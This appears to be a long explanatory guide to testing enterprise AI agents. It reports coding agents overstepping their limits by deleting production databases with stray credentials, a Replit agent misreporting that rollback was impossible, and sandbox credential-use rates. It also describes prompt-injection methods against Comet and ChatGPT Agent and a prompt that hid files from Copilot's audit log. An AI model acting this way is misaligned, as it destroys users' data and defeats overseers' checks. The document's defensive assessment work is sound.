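Microsoft said the fault did not give anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see. The known facts support this, since Copilot was summarizing emails for the people who wrote them. UNB reports that Microsoft's notice also appeared on a support dashboard for National Health Service staff in England, and that the health service said no patient information had been exposed.

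Microsoft also said its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact", which is harder to accept because Copilot processed emails that it should not have processed under the customers' policy. The rule was still enabled, but it was not operating for two folders. The rule matters even though an email's author is allowed to read it. If an assistant can also send messages, a prompt injection could make it send out any confidential text that reaches the model.

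Microsoft did not say how many customers the fault affected and did not answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had leaked. It classed the fault as an "advisory", a category that usually indicates limited scope or impact, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails*.

The Stack attributes the lack of early attention to the bland wording of the alert, which described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages". Willing's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* quotes a plainer notice to administrators that mentioned both the label and the data-loss policy. Even so, Tony Redmond of Office 365 IT Pros, who writes professionally about Microsoft's office software, had an affected system and learned of the problem only from a reader's comment.

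### Testing the rule with a planted email

Redmond then ran a test that any customer could copy. He sent an email labeled Confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat what it could find about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. Microsoft's fix had already reached his system, so the control passed. The same test in late January would probably have exposed the fault, because mail programs normally keep a copy of a sent message in Sent Items. Redmond remarks that this looks like a test Microsoft could easily have run before release.

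An assessor using this test should include in the email a detail that the question doesn't contain, such as an invented delivery date, to tell a leak from a guess. The assessor should also add a second, unlabeled email about a different invented project to check whether Copilot can find new messages at all. If Copilot can't find the unlabeled email, its failure to find the labeled one doesn't show that the control works. The assessor should also place labeled messages in several folders, because a test of the inbox alone would have passed throughout the fault.

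Microsoft warns that changes to a data-loss policy can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, so a test run straight after someone switches on a rule may fail only because the change hasn't taken effect yet. The assessor should first confirm that the rule is enforced. One of Microsoft's default Copilot policies, which looks for sensitive information in users' requests, starts in simulation mode and only logs what it detects. An administrator who sees it in the list of policies could wrongly assume that it blocks those requests.

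Some leaks would not indicate a fault. The documented rule does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before January 1, 2025, and Copilot's data-loss controls can't scan files that users upload with their requests. If a planted calendar invitation leaks, the control is working as documented but is insufficient for that data. The approver needs to know about this gap as much as about a fault.

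### The file missing from the audit log

Microsoft tells customers that, once auditing is on, the log automatically includes references to every resource Copilot accessed to answer a request. In July 2025, a researcher at Pistachio found that the log omitted a file if the user asked Copilot not to link to it. Pistachio says this worked on any file. An employee about to join a competitor could have used Copilot to read company documents without the log listing them, and a hospital could not have relied on the log to show who had opened a patient's records.

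The researcher reported the fault on July 4. Copilot's behavior had begun to change by July 10, and Microsoft set August 17 as the date for a full fix. Microsoft declined to assign a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track known flaws. According to the researcher, it first gave the reason that it would deliver the fix automatically, so customers had nothing to do, and later that it had rated the fault "important" and not "critical". On August 14 it told the researcher that it had no plans to disclose the fault.

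The fix was automatic, so customers didn't have to install anything, but it did not restore the entries already missing. Some customers may have needed to know that their records from before August 18 were incomplete, for example if they had used them in an investigation or a lawsuit. The gap may have lasted much longer than the six weeks between report and fix. Pistachio later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

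After the fix, Redmond repeated the test on his own system, as he describes in Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (August 22, 2025). He asked Copilot to summarize a document with the instruction "Don't link to the file and don't include it as a reference." This time the log included details of the files that Copilot had read.

To check the log more thoroughly, the assessor lists requests with the time, user and file that each should involve, including some in which the user asks Copilot not to link to the source or not to mention it. Microsoft lets administrators search for Copilot interactions and export the results, which the assessor can compare with the list line by line. The assessor needs to start from the requests because nobody can spot a missing entry by reading the log alone. The assessor should also wait a day before recording a gap, as Datadog did.

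The comparison should extend to wherever the security team reads the log. Many companies copy Microsoft's records into a separate monitoring system, and SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that Copilot's audit activity silently disappears if the Audit.General feed is unsubscribed. Microsoft's log could then be complete while the security team sees nothing from Copilot. Unlike the 2025 fault, this gap is in the customer's configuration, so the customer can fix it.

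### Whether vendor faults are beyond a customer's reach

Customers may reasonably ask why they should test for errors in code that they can neither see nor change. While the email fault was still active, Banerjee (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum how vulnerable its data protections were (*If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*). Vasil Michev, a volunteer moderator, replied that nothing can protect a customer's data from code changes, intentional or not. In his view, this is true of any online service that stores many customers' data on shared systems, and customers have to trust the provider.

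Michev is right that customers could not have prevented the email fault. No setting available to an administrator in January would have corrected Copilot's handling of Sent Items, and a SOC 2 report on a past period would not have warned anyone. Customers can still detect such faults, and in both of these cases people outside Microsoft did. In its first alert about the email fault, Microsoft referred to reports it had received, and the Pistachio researcher found the log gap with an ordinary Copilot account.

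Customers' own logs may have contained evidence of the email fault. Copilot's log entries include a field for each resource's sensitivity label, which Microsoft describes as helpful for identifying access to sensitive information. Searching January's entries for the Confidential label might have turned up the affected emails. A match would not have proved the fault, since Copilot can cite a labeled item without using its content, but it would have given an administrator a reason to run a planted-email test.

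A customer that knows about a fault can act before the vendor repairs it. It can suspend Copilot for staff who handle confidential mail, or at least tell them that the rule isn't working. If an agent hasn't gone live yet, the approver can refuse it access to the mailbox until the control passes. If Microsoft never wrote some log entries, the customer can't recover them, but it can mark the affected period as unreliable and look for other records of who opened which files.

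A test finds only the faults it triggers. A tester would readily think to send a labeled email, but might not think to ask Copilot not to link to a file. Once someone publishes a fault, other customers can easily add it to their tests, but there will be others that nobody has found. An approver should therefore not let the protection of very sensitive data depend on a single vendor control. If an agent doesn't need to read the legal department's mail, withholding access to that mailbox is safer than relying on a label to make the agent ignore it.

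### How long a passed test stays valid

A passed test can go out of date quickly. Datadog Security Labs recorded a successful retest of Copilot Studio's log on October 15, 2025, but the result remained valid for 29 days at most, and the customer had no part in the change.

Vendors also make deliberate changes that can put test results out of date. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes* mention upgrades to the default AI models, with GPT-5.4 as an example. An injection that failed on the old model may work on the new one, or the reverse, so earlier results from the planted-ticket test don't carry over. itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, another reproduced Microsoft notice, describes a rollout planned from mid-April 2026 that extends the data-loss rule to labeled Office files in all storage locations, including local devices.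 A finding from March that the rule didn't protect files on laptops might no longer be true by summer, even if the customer had changed nothing.

A customer can reassess controls when a change is announced, but faults occur without announcement, so the customer also needs to test on a schedule. The interval between tests limits how long a failure can go unnoticed. Suppose a fault lasts three weeks and the test always catches it when it is present. A daily test would find the fault within a day, and a weekly test within a week. A test every four weeks would miss it about one time in four, because the fault could begin after one test and end before the next.

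How often to repeat a test therefore depends on how long the organization could tolerate the control being down and how much work the test takes. Checking the data-loss rule with a planted email and one scripted question takes minutes, so a customer that relies on the rule could do it every day. The ServiceNow attack needs a test system and someone to vary the wording, so it is more practical to repeat it after each new release, and on a set date every few months in case ServiceNow changes something between releases.

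## Coding agents that deleted production databases

Coding agents write software and run commands for developers, so they can destroy data as well as leak it. A Replit user in July 2025 and a Cursor user in April 2026 each reported that an agent had deleted a production database, meaning the live data a business runs on. The Financial Times linked an AWS outage in December 2025 to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In each case, the agent was doing work that authorized people had given it, and no attacker was involved, but the agent's access extended well beyond that work.

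### PocketOS and the token for web domains

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent built into Cursor, a code editor, deleted the company's production data while running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described it in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He calls the model Anthropic's flagship, though according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* it had lost that position in mid-April.

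In Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine job in staging, a separate environment where developers try out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent searched for a credential that would allow the deletion and found an access token in a file unrelated to the job.

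Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, and Railway deleted the production volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

Crane says that Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, and he quotes its documentation, which warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars from companies that no longer had any record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations.

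### Railway's version, and Cursor's silence

Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that the API carried out the deletion immediately. It differs from Crane's account on the token and the backups.

Crane wrote that customers can't limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token can be narrowed to a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. These options control where a token works, but he mentioned no way to limit which operations it can perform there. If PocketOS needed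 the token for its production domains, a narrower one might still have been able to delete the production database.

Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up its own. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion but still didn't know more than 30 hours later whether recovery was possible. The data was therefore recoverable throughout, but only by Railway's staff.

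Railway's safeguard against accidental deletion gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it. In the company forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a customer, sungkhum, asked what Railway would change, and the reply confirmed that deletions through the API had no such grace period. Railway has since added one. An assessor who tested deletion only on the website would have seen the safeguard work and missed that it didn't cover the API, which the agent used.

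The blog post also promotes Guardrails, a feature that lets administrators disable certain actions for other team members. At the time, it offered only two policies, one for creating public web domains and one for opening public network connections. Neither covered deletion, so enabling both would not have protected a customer from this agent.

Crane also blames Cursor, whose documentation describes guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. He doesn't say how he configured Cursor's approval settings, so it is unclear whether those guardrails failed or were off. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's report contains no answer from either. Tom's Hardware said in a follow-up that it had seen no statement from either company about its part in the deletion.

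### Replit's code freeze

Replit is a service where people build and run software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, wrote on X that Replit's agent had deleted his company's whole database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to SFist (2025), he shared screenshots in which the agent acknowledged disregarding a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

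The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, he reported that the rollback worked. According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback covers database changes. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

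Replit, unlike Amazon, accepted the blame. Masad wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". Fortune (2025) reports that Replit began separating development databases from production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change live code.

### Kiro and the misconfigured role

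According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let the Kiro agent make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

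Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on. It said the same could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that, according to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorization by default but the employee involved had broader permissions than expected.

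Both accounts may be true, because a role that is too broad can permit a deletion that an agent then chooses to carry out. Amazon sells Kiro and has a reason to play down its part, while the newspaper's sources are anonymous. Amazon is right that the same role would have been dangerous for an engineer to hold. But an engineer would probably have been slower to delete a working environment to solve a smaller problem, so permissions that engineers have used for years without trouble may not be safe to give to an agent.

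### Instructions, confirmations and permissions

Vendors and customers often list instructions to the model alongside confirmation steps and permissions as safeguards against this sort of damage. A confirmation step pauses an action until someone approves it. A permission is a rule in the target system, such as the database or hosting service, that blocks any request the credential doesn't allow.

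| Case | Instruction to the model | Confirmation step | Permission in the target system |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Rules against destructive commands, not followed | None in Railway's API; Cursor's settings unknown | Token valid for the whole account |
| Replit | Code freeze and "show all changes", not followed | None reported beyond the instruction | Development agent could change production data |
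| Kiro | None reported | On by default; unclear whether anyone approved the deletion | Role broader than intended |

In at least two of the cases, instructions were in place but did not prevent the deletion. Instructions can fail because a model does not follow them or because they have gaps. The rule that PocketOS's agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and the request to Railway was not a git command. The rule's wording therefore did not cover deleting a database, though a careful employee would have seen that its purpose did.

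The agent's list of broken rules, which Crane treats as a confession, may not reflect how the model chose the command, because the model generated the list afterwards in reply to his question. Such explanations can be wrong even about plain facts, as the Replit agent's false statement about rollback shows. The command and the token's permissions are firmer evidence of what went wrong.

A confirmation step could have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because Crane had not asked for the deletion and would presumably have refused it. But if only the code editor or the website requires approval, an agent that can send requests straight to the API will bypass it. If the API requires the sender to type the volume's name, the agent can type it. Crane therefore wants confirmations that an agent can't complete itself, for example by text message or email. Abdelwahab points out that automated deployment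 programs rely on the API to act as soon as it receives a valid request, and a compulsory text message would break many of them. Delayed deletion avoids that problem, but it only helps if someone notices the mistake within 48 hours.

An enforced permission could have stopped all three agents. Replit could have given the development agent a database login that didn't work on production, which is roughly what the company then built. Amazon could have given its agent a narrower role. At PocketOS, a token restricted to staging would have been enough, or one restricted to domain operations if Railway had offered it. Otherwise, the only fix PocketOS controlled was to keep the token out of any file the agent could read.

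An agent that can't access production also can't repair it overnight. A company that wants such repairs can let the agent restart services and change settings, but require a credential that only people hold to delete anything.

### How often models use credentials they find

Stray credentials are a risk partly because models sometimes use them. Anthropic tested for this in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, with some of its barriers deliberately loosened. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

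The figures suggest that the PocketOS agent's use of a stray token was not a freak event, although they don't include Opus 4.6, the model in that case. They also show that changing the model can alter this risk more than twelvefold with the same barriers in place, which is why a new model version triggers a reassessment. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is not a basis for choosing a model, because it would take tens of thousands of scenarios per model to distinguish so small a difference from chance.

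A rate of 3.1% is low for a single task, but an agent that works all day may face many comparable situations. If each carried that chance independently, the agent would have about a 50% chance of using an outside credential at least once in 22 of them. The rate in an ordinary company could be higher or lower, because Anthropic chose the scenarios and weakened the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. The figures don't measure damage, since a model can use an outside credential just to read a file.

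Better training has evidently reduced the tendency, and customers have good reason to prefer a model that rarely shows it. They can't change the model's tendency themselves, but they can remove the credentials.

### Finding out what an agent can reach

An assessor should ask which credentials a coding agent can read, because an agent on a developer's computer can usually open every file that the developer can, unless a sandbox prevents it. Asking PocketOS which credentials it had given the agent would not have revealed the domain token, because nobody had given the agent that token.

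The assessor logs in under the account that the agent will use and searches the project folders, configuration files, saved logins of command-line programs and environment variables, which are settings that running programs can read. Scanning software speeds this up by looking for text in the format of known tokens, but it can miss an ordinary password in a note. The assessor should therefore also get a list of active tokens from each service the company uses and find out where each one is stored. The company should cancel any token that nobody can locate. The assessor records each credential's name and location but never the credential itself, because an agent could take it from the report.

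An agent can use some credentials, such as a password manager login or a token that can create new tokens, to get others. The assessor also has to check what those other credentials give access to.

The next step is to test what each credential allows. The test belongs in a copy of the system with invented data, and the copy needs its own account at the hosting company. PocketOS already had a staging environment, but the token it left within reach covered the whole account, production included. A tester who tried out that token in staging could have caused the same loss as the agent. It is safer to create a new token in the separate account by the same steps and then send requests directly to the API. For a token like Crane's, the tests might look like this:

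| Request sent with the token | Right result | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|
| Add a domain to a test service | Accepted | The token may have expired, so later refusals prove nothing |
| Delete a test volume | Refused | An agent that finds the token can destroy data |
| Change a setting in a second test project | Refused | The token works beyond the project it was made for |

In April 2026, the second request would have succeeded. The test takes a few minutes and doesn't need an AI model, because the permission is the same whoever sends the request. After the company narrows or removes a credential, the assessor repeats the requests, including the first, to check that legitimate work still goes through.

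### Restoring a backup before the agent goes live

Tests can miss errors in permissions, so the assessor also needs to know what the company could recover. A screen that lists last night's backup is evidence that backup is enabled, but only a restoration shows that it operates.

The assessor restores the latest backup into an empty system, times the restoration, and compares the record count and newest entry with those of the original. A company that backs up once a day can lose up to 24 hours of data, which may be tolerable for a product catalog but not for car reservations. Crane's newest usable copy was three months old, and a trial restoration would have revealed this before the original was deleted. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a later case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data.

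The backups must also survive whatever destroys the original. To test this, the assessor deletes a test volume through the API and checks whether its backups remain, then tries to delete the backups with each credential the agent can read. At least one copy should be kept with a different provider or in a different account, under a credential stored where the agent cannot access it.

A customer can't test the vendor's disaster backups in this way. Railway used its disaster backups to recover PocketOS's data, but Crane could neither see nor restore them. Unless a contract commits the vendor to restoring such backups within a stated time, the approver should count only the backups that the company has restored itself.

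## Outside security tests of Perplexity Comet and ChatGPT Agent

Customers can test their own settings and permissions, but few can attack an agent as a skilled and patient outsider would. Some vendors hire or work with specialists who can. In April 2025 the security company Trail of Bits tested Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, for its maker, Perplexity, and extracted private email. That July the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites on a user's behalf. CAISI found a way to take over an agent's session.

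### How a threat model produced the Comet tests

Comet's sidebar assistant can read the page the user is viewing, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. Because the user is often logged in to other sites, an attacker who can steer the assistant doesn't need a password to reach the user's email. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test these AI features before launch, and Trail of Bits published its account, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, in February 2026.

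They began with a threat model, a structured description of who might attack a system and by what route. Trail of Bits (2025) calls its method TRAIL, short for Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle. It has five main steps:

1. List the components in scope, such as programs, servers and stores of data.
2. Mark a trust boundary wherever a security control governs a connection between components, or ought to. Components that share boundaries form a trust zone.
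3. Pair each connection with the people who could misuse it.
4. Write threat scenarios, each describing how an attacker could exploit one connection that crosses a boundary.
5. Investigate the scenarios and turn confirmed weaknesses into findings, with a severity, a difficulty and a recommended repair.

The testers divided Comet into two main trust zones. The user's computer held browser profiles, browsing data and the cookies that keep a user logged in, while Perplexity's servers ran the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the browsing history moved data between the two zones. An attacker who influenced those tools could take private data from logged-in accounts or act in the user's name.

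Testers can derive a test case almost directly from this map. The connection carries a web page's text to the model, the attacker is anyone who can publish a page, and the data at risk is whatever the user's accounts contain. The tester publishes a page with malicious instructions, asks the assistant for an ordinary summary, and checks whether any email text reaches a server the tester controls. Testers can get both the attack route and what counts as a successful attack from the map, which they could not do from a list of known malicious phrases. However, they will probably overlook any route missing from the map.

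### The prompt injections that reached Gmail

Trail of Bits published five attacks built from four kinds of prompt injection. In each, the user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent email from the user's Gmail account to the attacker's server.

| Kind of injection | What the attacker's text posed as | Attacks using it |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization instructions | Steps needed to summarize the page | 3 of 5 |
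| Fake security mechanism | A check the agent had to complete | 2 of 5 |
| Fake system instructions | A message from the agent's operator | 2 of 5 |
| Fake user request | A message from the user | 1 of 5 |

Several kinds worked especially well together. The testers also found that an attack's success can depend on its wording. One attack worked with unintended spelling mistakes, but when the testers corrected them, the assistant recognized the message as fraudulent and ignored it, so a tester who tried only the corrected version would have recorded a pass.

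Trail of Bits gives no success rate or number of attempts, so its account shows that the attacks could work but not how often. That may be enough for a pre-launch audit, because one working route to a user's mailbox is a serious finding even if it fails most of the time.

The testers made five recommendations for any company that builds AI into a product:

- Map the system's trust boundaries and data flows before deployment.
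- Treat system instructions, user requests and outside content as separate levels of trust.
- Build a library of injection techniques and run it against the system regularly.
- Give the agent only the permissions its main job requires, then check what it can actually reach.
- Validate and monitor the text an agent reads, as with any other untrusted input.

Separating trust levels is the hardest measure to achieve, since everything reaches the model as text. Limiting permissions is the only one customers can apply without Perplexity's help. For example, if an employee runs the agent in a browser profile that isn't logged in to email, attackers can't use attacks like these to read the employee's mailbox.

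### What Perplexity had fixed when Brave tested Comet

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". According to Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams*, Comet had been out for about a month when Brave, which makes a competing browser, published a vulnerability in it on August 20, 2025.

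Brave's demonstration, described by Chaikin and Sahib in *Agentic Browser Security*, resembled the April attacks. Instructions were hidden in a comment on a public forum. When a user asked Comet to summarize the page, the assistant collected the user's email address and a one-time login code from Gmail and passed both to the attacker, who could then take over the user's Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib traced the fault to Comet giving the model part of the page without distinguishing it from the user's instructions. Trail of Bits' recommendation on trust levels addresses the same weakness.

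| Date in 2025 | Event | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| April | Trail of Bits reaches Gmail with five attacks | Perplexity says it closed the gaps before launch |
| July 25 | Brave finds and reports its attack | Comet still mixes page text with instructions |
| July 27 | Perplexity makes an initial fix | Not yet tested by Brave |
| July 28 | Brave retests | Fix incomplete |
| August 13 | Brave retests again | Attack appears patched |
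| After August 20 | Brave tests further | This kind of attack not fully mitigated |
| October 1 | Brave reports an attack through screenshots | No fix listed when Brave publishes on October 21 |

Perplexity may well have blocked the five attacks from April, but Polley's statement is the only evidence, because neither company has published a retest of them on the launched version. The underlying weakness was still there on July 25, when another page with different wording again gave an attacker private data from Gmail.

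The same distinction may explain a later disagreement between Perplexity and Brave. Perplexity's head of communications said of Brave's August finding, "This vulnerability is fixed", according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Brave had added a note to its post that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack. Both statements could be true if Perplexity had stopped the attack that Brave demonstrated while similar ones still worked. Brave had a commercial interest in finding faults in a rival's product, but it published a timeline and corrected its earlier conclusion that the patch seemed to work.

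The October attack used screenshots instead. Chaikin and Sahib report in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that text too faint for a person to notice could reach the model when a user took a screenshot and asked about it. A filter that examined only the text of web pages would have missed it. That autumn the security company LayerX also showed that a specially made link could lead Comet to take data from connected services such as email and calendars (Schneier on Security, *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, 2025). In a threat model, the screenshot and the link are separate inputs to the same model, and fixing one does not protect the others. It isn't clear whether either feature existed when Trail of Bits did its audit, so the testers may not have overlooked them.

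Chaikin and Sahib also want a product to check each proposed action against the user's request and to ask the user before any sensitive step, such as sending an email. Asking only before an email is sent would not have stopped Trail of Bits' attacks, which sent the data out through the browser. It is safer to require confirmation whenever private data is about to go to a new destination.

A customer considering Comet in 2025 could read Brave's findings but not the audit. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public sources up to the end of 2025 and found outside testing for only three of the 30 agents they examined, and none for Comet. A vendor may have commissioned a test without publishing it, as happened with the Comet audit, so customers have reason to ask for unpublished reports.

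### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It can browse the web, run code and read from connected services such as Google Drive. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025), CAISI had access before launch, which helped its team understand the system's architecture, and tested its security after launch by attacking the released system.

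OpenAI doesn't say what day CAISI found the flaws. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI published on July 17, mentions CAISI's early access only in connection with safeguards against biological misuse. It doesn't indicate that CAISI had checked the product for ordinary security flaws by then.

CAISI found two new software vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user was logged in. The flaws at first appeared useless because of other security measures in the product. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this early judgment to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's own post, the more direct source, attributes it to CAISI.

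After further analysis, CAISI combined the two flaws with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection. The combined attack bypassed several AI-based protections and succeeded about half the time, though OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

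This account comes almost entirely from OpenAI. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's short statement, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), confirms the collaboration and refers readers to the companies for details. OpenAI had a reason to emphasize the quick repair but little to gain by exaggerating the flaws.

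### Testing the whole system

OpenAI had already measured how well the model resisted prompt injection. The system card gives the share of cases in which it disregarded the planted instructions:

| Test | ChatGPT Agent | Earlier agent, Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented examples, text browser | 99.5% | Not given |
| Scenarios from earlier attacks, visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
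| Theft of data the agent must first fetch | 67% | 75% |

The test in the last row is the closest to the Comet attacks, in which the assistant had to open Gmail before it could leak anything. The new agent did worse on this test than its predecessor, which the 99.5% figure alone would not show.

OpenAI notes that these results cover the model alone. The product also had automated monitors and filters, restricted network access for code, and a "watch mode" that paused the agent on sensitive sites if the user looked away. The agent asked for confirmation before certain actions, and OpenAI had turned off ChatGPT's memory so that an injection couldn't extract it. These measures would presumably have stopped some of the thefts the model allowed, so 67% may understate users' protection.

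The scores could also overstate the agent's security, because they don't count flaws in the software around the model. No test of the model could have revealed the two vulnerabilities that CAISI found. A conventional security tester who examined the software and ignored the agent might have found both and then dismissed them, as CAISI nearly did. CAISI saw the attack only when the same team considered the software and the agent together.

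Newer models do better on injection tests. In August 2026 OpenAI reported average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for attacks hidden in material that its GPT-5.6 models processed, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The tests differ from those of 2025, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly. A customer also can't tell from these figures whether the product built around the model has an exploitable login page.

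SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* describes another ordinary web flaw, this one in the tool for building ChatGPT Workspace Agents. Attackers used this class of flaw long before AI agents existed. In this case, one successful phishing message to an employee could have let an outsider create and control a hidden agent inside the employee's organization.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Its tests of the complete product similarly uncovered configuration faults that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. Those gaps could have existed even if each safeguard worked well in isolation.

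An assessor can apply this to findings that a security team has put aside. Suppose an internal expense page has a flaw that only someone on the company's network can exploit, and the team rates it minor. If an agent on that network also reads email from outside, an attacker may be able to reach the page through the agent. The assessor should therefore reopen any finding that the team closed because another control blocks the attack, and test whether a hijacked agent can get around that control.

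### Retesting after a repair

Brave's retests changed the conclusion each time. Perplexity made its first fix on July 27, but Brave's researchers found the next day that the fault remained. Their August 13 assessment that it "appears to be patched" also turned out to be too favorable. OpenAI has not published a retest by CAISI, so the claim of a one-day repair relies on the company's own account. OpenAI described a longer exchange with the UK institute, in which the testers attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers attacked again.

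Repeating only the original attack is a weak retest. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Perplexity staff and university researchers, collected injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. It tested them on agents running seven models, with 1,024 tasks each. The unchanged injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. A program then rewrote each failed injection based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts in total. The success rate rose to 30.66% of tasks against the most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 5, and to 95.41% against the least resistant, Kimi K2.

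These are shares of tasks on which at least one attempt worked, not success rates per attempt. Some of the increase may come from more attempts rather than better wording, since the researchers did not report results for 64 unchanged attempts. But real attackers can also try repeatedly, so a near-zero result from replaying old attacks is weak evidence that an agent is secure.

The same study found that in 74% of the cases in which a model followed an injection, the model also flagged the page as an attack when asked separately. A model can evidently recognize an attack and still follow it, so a tester has to give the agent a real task and watch what it does, not just ask whether it sees a problem. Perplexity reports a 91% detection rate for an earlier detector of its own, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*, but a customer would still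 need to know what the agent does with the attacks the detector misses.

In a useful retest, the tester first repeats the original attack exactly to check the specific repair. The tester then changes the wording and the route, for example from page text to a screenshot or an attached file, to see whether the vendor has dealt with the underlying weakness. Finally, the tester runs ordinary tasks, because a repair can block legitimate work. Chen and colleagues found that even GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model with the best overall detection score, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages.

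Assessors can also use the threat model to decide when to test again. Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025) advises clients to update the model whenever a change adds a component, a trust zone, a new kind of attacker or a connection across a boundary. Any of these changes can trigger a reassessment. If a vendor adds a screenshot feature, for example, the assessor adds the new connection to the model and tests it before users get access. Trail of Bits also advises clients to record how they fixed each risk, or why they accepted it, so that the next tester knows which weaknesses remain.

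### Who approved the launches

Neither published account identifies who decided that the agent was secure enough to release, or what standard they applied. Polley, Perplexity's security lead, didn't say in his statement about Comet whether the launch decision was his. Trail of Bits doesn't say whether it repeated its attacks before launch, whether Perplexity made the launch conditional on the repairs, or which risks the company knowingly accepted.

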